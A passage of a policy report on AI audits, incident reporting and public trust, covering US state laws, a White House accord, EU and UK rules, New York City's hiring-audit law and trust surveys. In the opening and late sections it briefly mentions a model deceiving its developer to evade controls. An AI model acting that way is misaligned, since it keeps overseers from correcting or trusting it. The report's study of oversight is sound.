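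Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, since theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in "death or bodily injury". A hostile government could therefore steal a developer's most dangerous model, and the developer would have no duty to tell Illinois until somebody was hurt. California uses nearly the same wording. One category does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This could capture an important early warning, though the developer initially decides whether the risk has increased enough.

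### Registering and designating assessors

California enacted two laws about AI assessors in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also set procedures for suspending these organisations for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

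Developers do not have to use an assessor. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". An early draft gave developers a strong incentive to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have created demand for assessors, especially lenient ones, because an easily earned certificate would have given the same legal protection as a demanding one. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

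The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Applicants must list their certifications, describe their methods and explain the basis for any claims about accuracy. They don't have to pass an examination or find a flaw planted to test them, so registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

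AB 1405's best feature is that an audit report must describe the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. But the auditor gives the report to the client, who doesn't have to publish it. The rules on changing jobs also weakened as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of an audit. The final version only forbids the individuals doing the audit to seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it. It keeps a 12-month wait for people moving from the client to the auditor if they were responsible for the matter under audit.

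Virginia's HB 797, printed in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), only orders a commission to study whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible and, if the commission recommends a framework, to consider licensing those organisations. Some summaries imply that Virginia has gone further. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, for example, groups the act with the Illinois and California laws. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, hopes for a licensing bill in early 2027.

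The state timetables are poorly aligned. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on the day California's criteria are due and a year before California's register must open, so firms that no state has vetted may carry out the first compulsory audits.

### The White House accord and Congress

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. The companies have since agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December:

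- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

Under the accord, six companies could have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But the accord is voluntary, and it sets no date for finishing the audits. A company could meet the accord's deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met it through their agreements with METR and other assessors. As Desai pointed out, the accord also does not specify who qualifies as an assessor or how independent they must be.

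State law may give the accord some indirect force. From January 2027, Illinois forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that announced an audit that never took place might break that rule, although not hiring an auditor would break no law.

OpenAI backs a federal bill to embed outside evaluators in frontier companies, but Congress had not made such assessments compulsory by early December 2026. A national licence for the assessors is also under discussion. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) records that House members included one in a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they released on 4 June. Such drafts are released for comment, and members may change or abandon them before introducing a bill.

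Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers follow federal rules instead of its own, provided the federal rules require incident reports and independent audits that are at least as strict. The voluntary accord would probably not meet that test. Congress could also override state laws with weaker rules, which would leave Illinois's audit requirement without effect.

### Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the act's requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The maker then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark found on toys and electrical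 goods. A substantially modified system must be assessed again, which addresses some of the changes that make audit results go out of date.

For most of the uses the act lists, including hiring, the maker carries out this assessment itself. An outside organisation, called a notified body, has to check some biometric systems, and older laws already require outside checks for products such as many medical devices. A European employer who sees the mark on a hiring tool is therefore usually relying on the vendor's own assessment, not an independent audit. The mark is still more than an advertising claim, because lying in a declaration is illegal.

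The EU has also postponed most of these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because the technical standards that makers would use to show compliance were not ready. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, so companies that had prepared on time gained little from it.

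The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the act.

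Under the Code, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for developers that searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds no evaluators has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that developers benefit if evaluators remain scarce.

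Europe's rules are stronger than the American state laws in several ways. Under the Code, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. These powers will matter only if the Commission uses them, and there is little enforcement history to judge because its authority to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026.

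### Britain and the government institutes

Britain has no general law that requires frontier developers to accept outside assessment. Instead, the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models by agreement with the companies. The government created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its United States counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and also relies on voluntary agreements.

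Government institutes can do some work that private assessors can't. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon requires someone who knows which details are both secret and correct, and governments restrict that knowledge to people with security clearance. An institute can also share its methods with allied governments, as the nine countries and the EU did in their joint advice on automated testing. But neither the British nor the American institute can compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. If a company refused, an institute could test the public version, like anyone else, or complain to ministers.

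The British government also wants to build a profession of AI assessors. In its 2025 roadmap, it proposed a group of experts from industry, universities and professional bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills an assessor needs. The code and skills requirements could later support certification or registration of individual assessors. Accountancy and medicine developed in a similar way, through professional bodies that could expel members. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

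The plan would improve the supply of assessors without creating much demand for them. Companies that want to reassure customers may hire qualified assessors voluntarily, but a developer with something to hide has no reason to. Illinois has the reverse problem, with a duty to hire auditors but no state scheme for training or certifying them.

### An audit law in practice

New York City's law on automated hiring is the best available test of what happens when a government requires AI audits. The city began enforcing the 2021 law in July 2023. Besides publishing a yearly bias audit, employers must notify applicants that they use an automated tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6:

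(30 / 100) / (50 / 100) = 0.6

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from just 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so an employer can say that a recruiter always makes the final decision and conclude that it needs no audit.

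Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination. Hiring tools may mostly be fair by this measure, but the published reports would look the same if employers with bad results had decided that the law didn't apply to them or had stopped using the tools. An audit mandate that lets companies decide whether they are covered can therefore make an industry look better than it is.

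In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints, and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters never reached the department. Few people would have complained even if the helpline had worked, because rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part in the decision.

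Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its criteria, revenue and training compute, are much more definite than whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision, although outsiders can't easily check the compute figure. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every year from 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have. With so few companies involved, a missing name would be easy to spot. An overdue audit report would be too, but the act doesn't set a date for finishing one. It only requires developers to retain an auditor every year, and the 30-day deadline for publishing the report starts when the developer receives it.

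The comptroller's findings suggest that Illinois officials could miss as much as New York City's did if they only file the audit reports. Somebody at the state agency or the Attorney General's office has to read them, question weak ones and pursue violations. The act lets the agency charge developers for its administrative costs, so lack of money need not prevent this.

### Acting early or late

Legislators who act early have little evidence about which rules work and may make a poor one permanent. If they wait for clear evidence, it may come from a disaster, and by then companies will have built their businesses around the practices that caused it. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and it is worse for AI because the technology changes faster than most laws can.

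Lawmakers have legislated both too early and too late. The EU legislated early and then had to postpone much of its law because the standards were missing. New York City defined a hiring tool before employers had easy access to powerful language models. The US Congress acted late, setting up its board to oversee auditors only after Enron had collapsed and investors had lost their money.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents laws like SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and has public bodies verify their claims. Officials then use what they learn to write better rules. Some people who worked on the report now have a stake in the law. One has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and others have moved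 to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The strongest argument for this approach is that mistakes do little harm. If frontier AI turns out to be safer than many people fear, companies will have spent some money on paperwork. If it turns out to be dangerous, the state will already have reporting channels, trained staff and several years of records. SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, which makes a poor rule easier to correct. A law that prescribes a particular test has none of these advantages.

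SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives the state documents to read and lets the Attorney General sue, but it doesn't require independent audits or outside tests. The Carnegie report urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois comes closer to verification, although its auditors will check whether companies follow their frameworks, not whether the frameworks are adequate.

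The narrow definition of an incident also limits how much these laws can teach. Suppose, with invented figures, that accidents serious enough to report happen across the industry once every two years on average. Even at that rate, the chance of two years without a single report is:

e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

Officials who saw no reports in that time would learn little about whether the danger was real. If the law also required companies to report near misses, and these were ten times as common, officials would expect 11 reports in two years, and the chance of receiving none would fall to e⁻¹¹, or about 0.002%. Receiving none would then be strong evidence that near misses were rarer than officials had assumed, if companies noticed and reported them. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason. In most categories, the California and Illinois laws require a report only after an injury,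 so officials will get much of their evidence after the harm it was supposed to help prevent.

More evidence also doesn't guarantee a decision. None of the three state laws specifies a finding that would automatically lead to stricter rules, so each new report will restart the argument about whether the evidence is good enough. Legislators could settle part of that argument in advance by, for instance, requiring outside testing to begin within 90 days of any developer reporting that a model has evaded its controls. That would give companies a reason not to report, so findings from auditors and whistleblowers would also have to trigger the testing.

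## Informing the public and measuring its trust

Most of the laws in the previous section require developers to publish information, which helps the public only if people can understand it and draw the right conclusion. People may see the result of an audit only as a logo, which gives them almost no information and can be the same whether the audit was careful or careless.

### How results reach people

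Shorter formats for reporting on AI systems and their developers reach more people but leave out more of the conditions attached to the results. The system cards that developers publish often run to more than a hundred pages. An audit summary condenses an outside auditor's findings into a few pages. A certificate records that a system or organisation met a standard. A label or rating reduces the result to a symbol or a grade, such as the C+ that Anthropic received in an index of company safety practices.

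Candid reporting can also put a developer at a disadvantage. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* points out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, litigants and competitors, while a rival that publishes little avoids that exposure. A reader who compares two system cards may therefore find that the more honest company's card lists more faults.

Even a frank summary can be hard to interpret. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report makes clear to a lay reader that METR agreed the risk of catastrophe was low but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. "Outside reviewer agrees AI risk is low" and "Outside reviewer calls company's safety evidence inadequate" would both be accurate headlines, but they would leave opposite impressions on people who saw only one of them. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* warns that disclosure can feed misunderstanding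 when people are already distrustful.

The same reader can't learn what probability "low" stands for, or see the evidence withheld from the public version. The review also doesn't cover everyday failures, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether Claude gives sound medical advice.

### What surveys of trust measure

People can trust an AI system without trusting the company that made it or the government that regulates it. Surveys measure all three kinds of trust, and news reports often describe the results simply as "trust in AI".

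*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey of trust in the systems themselves. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and KPMG, which sells AI assurance, helped to fund it. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. When asked "How willing are you to trust AI?", 46% were at least somewhat willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Each person answered about AI in general or about one randomly chosen use. Healthcare was the most trusted use, at 52%, and hiring and promotion the least, at 42%. The overall figure may be somewhat high, because half the respondents had been to university and those respondents tended to trust AI more.

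In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, while the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Two-thirds of employees in the 2025 report said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Stated trust in AI is therefore a poor guide to how carefully people use it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 US adults, reports that use and self-reported knowledge of AI had grown in a year while trust stayed low and largely unchanged.

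Survey questions about AI developers cover motives as well as competence. In Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), "AI trust" mainly means trust that an AI brand will "do the right thing". Someone could believe that of a company and still doubt its chatbot's answers. Gillespie and colleagues asked how confident people were that big technology companies would develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence, but only 39% were willing to trust AI systems. The two questions used different scales, so the gap is only rough evidence that people judge the companies and their products differently.

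Trust in regulators depends partly on who is in government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", up from 62% in 2024. Among Democrats and people who lean towards them, the figure rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. The two groups were probably not responding only to the quality of AI regulation, since they moved in opposite directions.

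*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults by the polling centre AP-NORC from 24 to 28 September. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Asked which party they trusted more to handle AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. These questions don't measure trust in particular AI systems. Someone who thinks AI is developing too quickly and trusts neither party to handle it could still trust the AI system that reads their X-rays.

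Trust in regulators varies widely between countries. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, but the share ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India (*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*).

### Whom people trust to test AI

When surveys ask who should test AI, respondents generally favour outsiders. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 72% of US adults said independent experts should run safety tests before release. Respondents could choose more than one option, and fewer chose the government (48%) or each company (37%). In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

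People can support the principle without having an assessor in mind. Verasight also asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe", the US government or Anthropic. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, but 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. That is a sensible answer from someone who has seen no evidence, and leaving it out would have led people to give opinions they didn't hold.

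The wording of the question matters too. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025 (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). They wanted to know who should oversee advanced AI, but asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" it. The most common answer was "none of the above". Some people may want an international body to inspect AI companies without wanting it to run their models, but their answers to this question wouldn't show that.

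Gillespie and colleagues asked people what would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Of the eight measures listed, the right to keep one's data out of the system ranked highest, at 86%, and assurance by an independent third party ranked lowest, at 74%. People may value protections they can use themselves more than an inspection they never see. But agreeing with such statements is easy, and the survey didn't test whether a real certificate would change anyone's behaviour.

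### Labels and explanations in experiments

A good label should make people rely more on sound systems and less on flawed ones. Suppose that researchers show people equal numbers of sound and flawed systems, with these invented results:

| | Rely on the sound systems | Rely on the flawed systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Label A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Label B | 70% | 30% | 50% |

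Label A persuades people without informing them. Label B helps them tell the systems apart, but a survey of average trust would show no change.

Most research on AI labels can't distinguish between a label that helps people tell good systems from bad ones and a label that raises trust in both. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A certification label made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially when the stakes were high. But participants judged described scenarios, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of the systems, so the result fits either kind of label.

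Experiments on explanations come closer to a proper test, because researchers can compare how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

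Chatbots can have the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent explanation may just sound competent, whereas sources and contradictions give readers something to check.

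Explanations can reduce mistaken reliance if they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the system's answer easy to verify, people caught more of its errors. They also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money by being right. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. However, most claims about a frontier model's safety don't have a right answer that anyone can confirm, as a maze does.

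More information can also lower trust for good reasons. Dwork and Minow describe an experiment in which people who could give feedback to an algorithmic system came to trust it less, perhaps because they noticed how often it was wrong. If the system was inaccurate, those people had become better judges of it, even though a company that wanted more trust would count the result as a failure.

### Trusting the institution instead

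Most people couldn't read a report on every AI system, even if all the reports were good. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public can't judge AI systems one by one. People often don't know they are dealing with AI, lack the expertise to assess it, and can't easily refuse it, so their distrust puts little commercial pressure on the companies responsible.

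Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can trust AI only as an institution, meaning the rules that companies must follow and the means of enforcing them. Similarly, patients trust an unfamiliar doctor because they recognise the white coat and assume that somebody has checked the doctor's training and would punish serious misconduct. On this view, people need to see regulators catch and penalise offenders, because rules lose their authority when companies break them freely. Trust is also stronger when powerful officials are themselves subject to checks.

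X-rays are a precedent for how AI could gain public trust. According to Dwork and Minow, public distrust of X-rays led to demands for regulation, and they gained widespread trust once there were rules, professional training and safety standards.

The Melbourne survey also provides some support. In a statistical model of the answers, Gillespie and colleagues found that trust in AI was most strongly associated with confidence in institutions and existing safeguards (a weight of 0.62), followed by expected benefits (0.23), knowledge of AI (0.11) and concern about risks (−0.08). The model can't show what causes trust, because people who feel positive about AI may also be more inclined to trust its regulators.

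The survey also suggests that confidence in the rules may have little to do with the rules. Although 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, 43% thought current laws were adequate to make its use safe. The two groups must overlap:

83% + 43% − 100% = 26%

At least a quarter of respondents were therefore satisfied with rules they couldn't have named. Some of them may have assumed that a competent government had dealt with the matter. That assumption would have been wrong in New York City, where the law on hiring tools is poorly enforced.

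### Certificates that reassure without protecting

People who rely on institutions can mistake a certificate for enforcement when nobody is enforcing anything. TRUSTe, for example, was a company that certified websites' privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others and found that TRUSTe's were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, so visitors would have judged these sites better by ignoring the seal than by trusting it. The seal was easy to get, and it was most valuable to sites that visitors had reason to doubt. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

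An AI certificate could fail in the same way if developers could choose a lenient assessor and readers couldn't tell which assessors were strict. Buyers who discovered this might discount every certificate, including those from strict assessors.

Official ratings don't necessarily protect people either. Los Angeles began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and an influential study linked the grades to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the link with better data and found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, probably because a large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across the region. Hygiene grades may still be useful, but they are no longer good evidence that a simple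 public rating makes people safer.

### What a public report should contain

To decide how far to trust a result, a reader needs to know its scope, how certain it is, what the assessor didn't check, who paid and when the result expires. Here is how a summary might cover these points for a hospital's note-summarising software, with invented details:

| Item | What the summary would say |
|---|---|
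| **Scope** | We tested version 4.2 on English notes about adult patients, using this hospital's settings. |
| **Result and confidence** | The software left out a serious allergy in 3 of 1,000 summaries. The true rate is probably between 1 and 9 in 1,000. |
| **Not checked** | We did not test children's notes or handwritten notes, or whether doctors notice omissions. |
| **Who paid** | The vendor chose us and paid a fixed fee. It read this report before publication but could not change it. |
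| **Expiry** | This result expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model, its instructions or its filters. |

A patient could understand this summary without knowing how the software works. A doctor could see that it supports using the software for adults, as long as somebody checks allergies against the original notes. A doctor couldn't learn either of these things from a certificate that read "independently assessed for safety". The expiry date also has to be enforced, since TRUSTe's seals stayed on websites it hadn't rechecked.

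A frontier developer's result will often be a judgment such as "low risk" instead of an error rate. The summary should then state what probability or comparison the judgment stands for, or say that the assessor can't give one. If the company removed evidence from the public version, readers need to know whether the conclusion depends on that evidence.

Before a regulator makes a reporting format compulsory, it could test several formats on a few hundred members of the public. For each format, some people would read a summary of a sound system and others a summary of a flawed one, then decide whether to use the system for a particular task. The regulator should choose the format that produces the largest difference between the two groups' decisions, even if another format produces more trust overall.
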